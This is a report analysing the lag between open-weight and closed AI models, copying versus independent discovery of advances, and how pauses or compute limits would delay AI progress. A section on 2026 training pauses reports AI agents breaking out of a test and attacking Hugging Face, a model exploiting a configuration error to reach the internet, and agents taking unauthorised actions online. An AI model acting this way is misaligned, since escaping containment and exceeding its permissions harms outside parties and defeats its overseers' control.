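Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares open-weight and closed models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, compares the models' hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is a newer comparison of the same skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a test in which models reason about photographs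 of half-built IKEA furniture. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the most recent figures, which count the days that open models took to reach earlier top scores.

| Comparison | Source | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed, general ability | Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open and closed, general ability | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
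| Open and closed, hacking | AISI | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Open and closed, hacking | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed, hacking | Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open and closed, furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open and closed, top scores | Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Amazon Ergo) |
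| Chinese and American | Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

These figures come from different tests, so the table doesn't show a trend. The lag can depend on the task. On short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

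The four-month figure for general ability rests on a lenient standard for catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of comparisons based on repeated resampling of the test scores. When the open model needed the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months.

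The gap in scores also suggests a longer lag. It averaged 8 points, and the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed developers do not always release their best models.

The top AI companies often overtake one another. GPT-4 led the index from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed 17 times by June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

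Some of these changes in the lead were between models from the same company. Epoch AI lists five successive leaders among reasoning models: OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro. In two of those four changes, one OpenAI model replaced another.

The lead often passed between companies too quickly for one to have copied the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead on 31 March 2025, and o3 took it back for OpenAI 16 days later. OpenAI could not have trained o3 in that time, and it had already announced the model in December 2024. The two companies were clearly working in parallel, but both were building reasoning models, an approach OpenAI had made public six months before Gemini 2.5 Pro. This case therefore does not show that Google would have found the approach on its own.

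### From o1 to R1 and k1.5

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Users could already get some of this through chain-of-thought prompting. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems many times and the training makes whatever led to good answers more likely.

OpenAI released the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. It disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and that accuracy rose with both more training and longer reasoning before answering. It reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. It also published a few complete chains of reasoning as examples.

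OpenAI did not disclose the training algorithm, the practice problems or how it graded answers. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. One reason it gave was competitive advantage, since rivals could have used the full reasoning as training data.

DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November, 69 days after OpenAI's release. DeepSeek published R1 and Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's release. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model.

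DeepSeek disclosed far more than OpenAI had. It released R1's parameters and a paper that describes an experimental version, R1-Zero. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained an ordinary language model on problems whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for following a required format, without first showing it worked examples. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

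The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and grades each answer against the rest of the group. If answer *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the model answers a question four times and is right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Comparing answers this way removes the need for a second network that predicts how well the model will do.

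For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a few thousand worked examples and more rounds of training, and the AIME score reached 79.8%. The paper also lists two methods that failed: searching through a tree of possible next steps, and using a network to grade every step of the reasoning.

Moonshot published the method behind k1.5 but not the model's parameters. It too had rewarded final answers, without using tree search or a step-by-step grader. It put more emphasis on long reasoning, allowing up to 128,000 tokens of text, but discouraged the model from writing more than it needed. Moonshot reported an AIME score of 77.5%.

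Other developers also followed within months. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), some used several times less compute than OpenAI had. Its author had heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement.

### What does a four-month lag prove?

The followers knew from the start that the approach worked. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the popular story that once Roger Bannister ran a mile in under four minutes in 1954, others realised they could too. John Landy beat Bannister's time 46 days later. But Landy had been running close to four minutes for more than a year, so he might have broken the barrier that summer anyway. Similarly, DeepSeek and Moonshot might have succeeded about as soon without knowing that the approach worked.

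A few hints about a system's design can save other developers a lot of searching. In late 2020 DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but described its design only in outline. Within seven months, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. The team knew the general design but not the exact architecture or training method, which DeepMind published the same day RoseTTAFold appeared.

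A follower can also train on the leader's outputs, which developers loosely call distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though it calls the evidence patchy. A fourfold cut would equal about a year of growth in compute budgets at the rate Gundlach and colleagues use. Followers can also hire the leader's staff, and researchers at different companies talk to one another.

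A short lag is therefore compatible with very different pass-through ratios. In each row of the table below, a follower matches the leader after four months. The table shows how late the discovery would be if the leader had been one or three years late.

| What the follower would have done alone | Leader 1 year late | Leader 3 years late |
|---|---|---|
| Made the discovery after 4 months anyway | 4 months (ratio 0.33) | 4 months (0.11) |
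| Made the discovery after 18 months | 12 months (1) | 18 months (0.5) |
| Never made it | 12 months (1) | 36 months (1) |

Release dates alone don't show whether a follower copied an advance or discovered it independently. If the original discovery had come a year later, a copier would have shortened that delay only if it could have made the discovery itself within the year.

After DeepSeek released R1, Mark Chen, a senior research leader at OpenAI, congratulated the company and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. In the same week, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Both could be true, since DeepSeek might have worked out the training method independently and still used text from OpenAI's models as data.

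### How to tell copying from discovery

The best evidence would be work that began before the leader disclosed anything, and DeepSeek had done some. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it published the GRPO algorithm in a paper on training a language model to do mathematics, so it was already using reinforcement learning on maths problems. However, it has not disclosed when it started work on R1. The November preview suggests either an early start or a very fast response.

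Moonshot's history is more ambiguous. Flood Sung, a researcher on k1.5, wrote after its release that a Moonshot co-founder had seen the value of long reasoning more than a year earlier. The co-founder had trained a very small model to do arithmetic on long numbers by writing out every step, with strikingly good results. But Moonshot gave the idea little priority, mainly because long answers are expensive to produce. By this account, the company had part of the discovery before o1 but did not pursue it until OpenAI showed its value.

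An early start is not conclusive either, because information can leak. Reuters reported on a secret reasoning project at OpenAI in November 2023 and again in July 2024. A rival that began work in August 2024 would have started before the official announcement but after both reports.

Internal records could settle much of this, but companies rarely publish them. In patent interference cases, rival inventors could use dated notebooks to show what each had done and when. AI companies have better evidence, because their computers automatically record when each experiment ran and how much compute it used. R1 would look like a parallel discovery if DeepSeek was already using more and more compute on long reasoning in the summer of 2024, but if that use jumped in the last two weeks of September, o1 was probably the cause.

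Technical choices are weaker evidence that other labs worked out the method themselves. Many outsiders guessed that o1 relied on tree search or on grading each step, and OpenAI had published research on step-by-step grading in 2023. DeepSeek and Moonshot both ended up with a simpler method that OpenAI had not described, and DeepSeek reported trying the other two first. A team that had obtained OpenAI's recipe would have had less reason to try those. Still, this shows only that the labs could work out the method once they were looking for it.

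Researchers can also check how much a developer relied on a rival's outputs. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included text written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added this text deliberately. It then tried similar reinforcement learning on Qwen2-7B, which Alibaba had released three months before o1. The model's maths scores still rose substantially, so the method doesn't depend on having o1's reasoning to imitate. Another approach is to compare the words and phrases that different models overuse. *Keeping up with the GPTs* is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, since there were also suggestions that Anthropic's models had trained on DeepSeek's data.

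The evidence suggests that DeepSeek, at least, would eventually have built a reasoning model without o1. We don't know whether that would have taken six months or two years, so we also don't know the pass-through ratio for a delay in o1.

### Backpropagation, found several times and slow to spread

Backpropagation, the method by which nearly all neural networks learn, is also a well-established case of independent discovery, but the discoveries made little difference for years. The method starts from the error in the network's output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. A training program can then adjust every parameter at once. Backpropagation takes roughly as much work as a few runs of the network, whereas testing a million parameters one at a time would take about a million runs.

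Several people arrived at it separately:

- In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described the underlying calculation in his master's thesis. He wanted to trace rounding errors in computer programs and did not mention neural networks.
- In 1974 Paul Werbos set out the method in his doctoral thesis at Harvard. He later recalled how hard it had been to interest anyone in using it for neural networks.
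- In 1985 David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France each published a version for neural networks.
- In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published theirs in *Nature* and showed that it let the inner layers of a network learn useful features. Most researchers learned of the method from this work.

If Werbos had finished his thesis five years late, neural network research would probably have gone much as it did, making the pass-through ratio near 0. Uptake was the limit, since few people in the 1970s were working on neural networks and their computers were too slow to train large ones. Even after 1986, neural networks took more than 25 years to succeed because they needed large datasets and graphics chips.

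The 1986 paper might have mattered more than Parker and LeCun's independent discoveries suggest, because it persuaded people to use the method. OpenAI may have similarly persuaded Moonshot. If Flood Sung's account is right, a later release of o1 could have delayed k1.5 even though Moonshot had already seen that long reasoning worked. Counting independent discoverers can therefore overstate how well a field is protected against delays, if most of them are waiting for somebody else to show that the idea is worth the money.

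### Does secrecy lengthen the lags?

Some developers are sharing less than they used to. A September 2026 analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* on the Japanese technology site @IT, found that developers now generally wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its parameters, increasingly for commercial reasons. Meta moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to K2. Shortly after K3 came out in July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were improperly distilling American models, and hinted at bans or sanctions.

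If secrecy blocked copying completely, each lag would grow to the time the follower would need to make the advance on its own. In the middle row of the table above, the lag would grow from 4 months to 18. But a company that sells a model can't hide that the model exists or what it can do, and customers can always collect its outputs. OpenAI kept most of o1's training secret, and rivals still matched it in about four months.

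GPT-4's design was also secret, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, took more than a year to match it. Matching GPT-4 may have taken longer than matching o1 because GPT-4 was expensive to train. Few companies could have copied it quickly even with full instructions, while a reasoning model mostly required know-how. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Secrecy probably matters most for advances like o1, which are cheap to reproduce once a rival knows how.

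The measured lags show no clear effect so far. The gap in general ability grew from three months to four, but AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed. In December 2026, Raschka put the best open model only 93 days behind.

These measurements could miss the effect anyway, because they count from the date the leader releases a model. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it privately until June, and a rival matches it in September. The measured lag is three months, even though the rival took eight months longer to reach the same point. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that Anthropic's partners were already using Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before any public release. If companies hold back their best models for longer, the measured lag can shrink while the real lag grows.

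Secrecy also means that an accident at a leading company delays the others less, because more companies have to do the early research themselves when they cannot copy one another. But repeating one another's experiments slows all of them, even when nothing goes wrong.

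## What would a pause or a shortage of compute do to later AI progress?

If one AI company falls behind, a rival can often supply a similar model within months, but a severe chip shortage or an agreed pause would slow every company at once. No interruption that affects the whole industry has lasted long enough for anyone to measure its effect, so most of the evidence comes from models of AI progress. Their estimates of the resulting delay range from two or three days to seven years, mainly because they describe very different interruptions.

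### If compute grows more slowly

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months, and developers' compute also grew exponentially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out what happens to the horizon if compute grows more slowly.

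Their model has two equations. The first is

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

where *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is the compute used for training, and *A* measures how good the algorithms are. If a new algorithm does as much with half the compute, *A* doubles. The product *AC* is called effective compute, and *F* can be any smooth function.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve. It is Jones's equation for the growth of ideas, with compute for experiments, *E*, in place of researchers:

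d*A*/d*t* = *a* · *A*^(1 − *β*) · *E*^*λ*

As before, *a* is a constant, and a positive *β* means that ideas get harder to find. The equation assumes that only compute limits research on algorithms, so hiring more people or running more AI researchers would not speed it up.

The main result follows in three steps:

1. If *E* grows at a steady rate *g*, the growth rate of *A* settles at (*λ*/*β*) · *g*. Because compute is growing so fast, most of this adjustment takes only months.
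2. If training compute also grows at rate *g*, effective compute grows at (1 + *λ*/*β*) · *g*.
3. Let *γ* be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon then grows at *γ* · (1 + *λ*/*β*) · *g*.

Since the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, *γ* must have been constant too. If *γ* stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

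For example, suppose *γ* is 1/2, *λ*/*β* is 1, and compute triples every year. Algorithms then also become three times as good every year, effective compute grows ninefold, and the horizon triples. If compute instead triples every two years, the horizon also takes two years to triple.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether *γ* is constant using two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in compute but use nearly the same algorithms. The horizon rose at a fairly steady rate across about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this result decisive, partly because they had only two families and estimated many of the horizons from other test scores.

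Their forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, as reported in the news in September 2025. In these projections, compute falls below its earlier trend in about 2028. They assumed that after 2030 it would keep growing at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
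| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability, if extra compute helps less and less | 7 years |

The delay is longer for more distant milestones because the slowdown never ends. If the horizon doubles every seven months until 2028 and every 14 months after that, a milestone one doubling into the slow period comes seven months late, and one four doublings in comes 28 months late. Models reach any given task length later at 80% reliability than at 50%, so more of the wait for month-long tasks at 80% falls in the slow period. The same pattern appears in a field whose effort permanently grows more slowly, and it doesn't show that a one-off delay would grow.

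Adding human researchers changes the result only slightly. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The forecast depends much more on its baseline. Suppose that a milestone is seven doublings of the horizon away at the start of 2026, and that the horizon's growth rate halves at the start of 2028. If the horizon doubles every seven months before the slowdown, the milestone comes about 25 months late. If it doubles every four months, six of the seven doublings happen before the slowdown, and the milestone comes only four months late. Larger spending plans would also shorten the delay, because compute growth would then slow later or less sharply than OpenAI projected in 2025.

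Recent progress at Anthropic raises a more basic problem for the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which only faster growth in compute can speed up progress while *γ* stays the same. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main finding. Since October 2025, the company's scores on an index of tests have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. This doesn't refute the model, because the index isn't the time horizon and Anthropic may have given more compute to experiments. But it does suggest that something besides compute can speed up progress, in which case slower compute growth would cause a shorter delay than the table shows.

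### If a company suddenly loses most of its compute

If a company lost 90% of its compute at once, its progress would become about 6 times slower, according to the median of a 2026 estimate (80% interval 3.5 to 8). The estimate comes from a modified version of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI will automate AI research.

The cut applies equally to training, experiments and the AI systems that do research, and compute then stays at the lower level. The comparison is with the same company if its compute and staff had stopped growing at the same moment without any cut, not with today's AI developers, whose compute grows every year. Two milestones that would be one year apart with frozen compute would be about six years apart with a tenth of it.

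Progress slows less than tenfold because the company still has its best model and can keep training it. Software research also slows less than proportionally, since the company can drop its least promising experiments first. Suppose the cut directly makes this research *r* times slower, and let *N* be the overall slowdown.

At any given level of ability, the company with less compute has better software than it would otherwise have had, because it took longer to get there. It trains with a tenth of the compute but progresses at 1/*N* of the speed, so its software must be 10/*N* times as good. Better software is harder to improve further, which slows research by another factor of (10/*N*)^*β*. So

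*N* = *r* · (10/*N*)^*β*, which gives *N* = (*r* · 10^*β*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

If *r* is 4 and *β* is 1, *N* is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. If software quickly becomes harder to improve, *N* approaches 10. If it barely becomes harder, *N* is close to *r*.

The estimate treats all AI progress as one continuous training run, but developers sometimes have to start a new model from scratch. That would take much longer with a tenth of the compute, so the real slowdown might be larger. The slowdown also depends on when the cut happens. If it came two years before AI could fully automate coding, the median slowdown would be closer to 5.

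The delay depends just as much on how compute grows after the cut. If the company's compute started growing fourfold a year again right away, it would regain its old level in about 20 months. Under Whitfill and colleagues' equations, the company would then stay about 20 months behind its old path rather than fall further behind.

### New compute takes longer and longer to build

Compute may grow more slowly even if nobody restricts it. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and putting the finished model to use. A small developer can rent chips within days, but a very large one has to wait for new data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories to be built.

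| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

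Epoch AI expects investors to increase spending in steps rather than pay for a thousandfold increase at once, because the returns are so uncertain, and to wait for the results of each step before paying for the next. Longer lead times then delay every later round. At the time of Epoch AI's analysis, OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of compute, and this was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars' worth in about 2030, but with longer lead times Epoch AI expects this in about 2035.

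The effect could be smaller. Epoch AI thinks lead times might increase only half as fast. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though one to two years is more typical. A developer can also use a larger share of its existing chips for training. Epoch AI thought this might keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two, even if the total stock of chips grew more slowly.

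Because lead times are so long, a company that also stops construction during a pause in training has no new compute to catch up with afterwards.

### Can developers catch up after a limit ends?

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts argues that a government cap on the compute anyone may use to train a model will be followed by rapid progress only if the cap ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and only if developers can then reach roughly the level they would have reached without it.

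A cap could end suddenly if the law expired, a court struck it down, or a government became alarmed by a rival country's progress. But a government could also raise the cap gradually, so that developers could never jump ahead. A permanent cap that nobody could evade would also prevent rapid catch-up, however many unused chips there were.

The second condition depends on how much developers learn from each step. Stein-Perlman suggests asking how good a model the size of GPT-4 would have been if trained in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute was the main obstacle, and developers could quickly regain lost time after a cap. If it would have been much worse, developers needed the experience of building the models in between. He thinks a very large training run goes better if the developer did one a tenth as large a year earlier, but he doesn't know how much better.

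Full catch-up is also less likely because better models bring in money, attract staff and produce data for later models. Stein-Perlman concludes that the effect of a pause would probably fall between his two simple cases, in which developers regain all of the lost progress or none of it.

Companies might hope to make up the difference by running thousands of copies of a model as researchers on chips that had stood idle. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he argues that research can't be divided without limit. Unlike a second robot factory, which doubles output even if it copies the first one's design, a second research team adds no knowledge if it writes the same paper as the first.

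Some research steps have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose a company needs five rounds of experiments to design its next model, each round takes two months, and each depends on the results of the last. If a pause prevents it from starting for a year, it may return with ten times as many chips. It can then run ten versions of every experiment at once, but the five rounds still take ten months, so the model comes a year late. Chips that do each calculation faster would reduce the delay, as would results good enough to let the company skip a round.

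Researchers also have to combine their findings and avoid repeating one another's work. AI systems have some advantages here, because they can share code and logs instantly and a new copy needs no training. But copies of one model tend to think alike, so a thousand of them may pursue much the same ideas.

In standard models of AI progress, adding researchers always helps by the same proportion. Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once, and better tools can raise that limit. If the limit rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, progress accelerates as it does in the standard models. If it rises more slowly than that supply but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it indefinitely.

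Nobody knows which of these applies to AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. The result would also help predict how well a company could catch up after a pause. If a thousand agents achieved hardly more than a hundred, the company couldn't recover much lost time by running more of them.

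### Does AI that does AI research make a delay last?

AI systems now help build their successors, so a delay in AI progress also delays AI research. METR's findings at Anthropic are the most direct evidence of how strong this feedback is.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. If the pace of progress has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without that extra help, so the help accounts for about 40% of today's pace. Staff told METR that they mainly use the models as assistants and that fully autonomous work still contributes little, though there were signs it would soon contribute more.

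These figures are very uncertain. METR thinks the speed-up since October 2025 could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The tests mostly have answers that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Individual productivity gains may also speed up research by less, because someone who finishes an analysis in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for a training run.

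Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

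According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the result surprised the METR team, which had not expected much acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

During a pause, a company would keep its current AI assistants but lose the better ones it would have built. Like the loss of other progress that supports further research, this can bring the pass-through ratio closer to 1 but doesn't by itself push it above 1.

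This applies only if the research stops. If a company delays one large training run while its staff and AI assistants continue to work, very little may be lost. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the effect of a six-week delay to pretraining that Anthropic announced in November. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a huge amount of text. Lifland estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of only two to three days. Dividing that by six weeks gives a ratio of about 0.05 to 0.07. He thinks his estimate is slightly too low.

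He also modelled a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop more capable ones. The table gives his median estimates.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

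The longer rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement, however small, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. The two-week rule postpones progress much more than the six-week delay to pretraining does, because it weakens the feedback and applies again to each new model. These repeated delays add up, so the total can exceed a single waiting period.

Lifland's figures depend on the AI Futures Model, which has no data from real pauses. The figures are also for a future in which AI does more and more of the research. If human researchers and large training runs matter for longer than the model assumes, a delay to pretraining would slow AI progress more, and a waiting period would slow it less.

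### What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic paused?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. The next month, OpenAI said it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also moved resources to safety work, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. OpenAI said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its systems. They found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program,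 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic also stopped some of its reinforcement learning in the summer, after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described the halt as temporary, and Anthropic said it lasted several weeks.

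Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had separately delayed the pretraining of a new model by more than a month to protect it better against theft. In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a 30 November essay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that Anthropic had moved the start from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve both security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

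| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Part of its reinforcement learning | Two weeks, in August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | Some of its reinforcement learning | Several weeks in the summer |
| Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

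Anthropic continued to release models. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These dates are weak evidence of how much the pauses slowed progress, because the models may have finished most of their training beforehand, or might have come out earlier without an interruption. A delay to pretraining in November can affect only models released later.

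Calculating a pass-through ratio requires knowing when the later models would otherwise have arrived. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the six weeks would be mostly slack, and the ratio would be close to 0.

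The other pauses are too short to show up in test scores. Earlier in 2026 the top score on Epoch AI's index was rising by about 14 points a year, so 11 days of progress is about 0.4 points. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's own pace had roughly doubled in a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. That trend is too uncertain for an analyst to tell whether a model was two weeks late.

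Neither company stopped all its work. Chips that OpenAI wasn't using to train its best models could run security tests or smaller experiments, and some of that work may help later models. But another reader of StanislavKrym's post says that Anthropic has moved a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to alignment and safety. If they stay there, progress could slow for much longer than six weeks, and people would wrongly attribute some of that slowdown to the pretraining delay.

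Anthropic has started to work with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could run a better test by recording the planned dates for training runs and experiments before a pause, then comparing them with the actual dates a year later. They would still have to judge whether the original plan was realistic.

### Could slowing down buy a year or two?

Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), two months before he described the delay to pretraining. He writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers used the time for alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry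 out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that stopping AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. It proposes that the law require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for each new model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

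Lifland estimates that these measures would delay AI progress by much less than a year. Even the longer waiting period would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by at most about five months. He also doubts that a year or two would be enough, because he thinks researchers may need many years to learn how to make AI safe once it far exceeds human abilities. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement with China.

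Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's rules give the company too much discretion. The 14-day rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. A tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning, for example, could make the model both safer and better at research.

Stein-Perlman raises a different concern, that a year is more useful to safety researchers when AI is close to dangerous levels, because they can study more powerful models then. If a cap on compute gives them an extra year now but leads to rapid catch-up later, they may lose some of that more useful time. A waiting period carries less of this risk if it stays in force throughout.

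The length of the delay also depends on who slows down. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American companies stopped and Chinese developers continued at the same pace, the world's most advanced AI would be delayed by at most about 6 to 12 months, however long the halt lasted. That would be true only if Chinese developers could make the same advances alone. If they rely on copying American models, an American halt would slow them down too, and the delay could be considerably longer.
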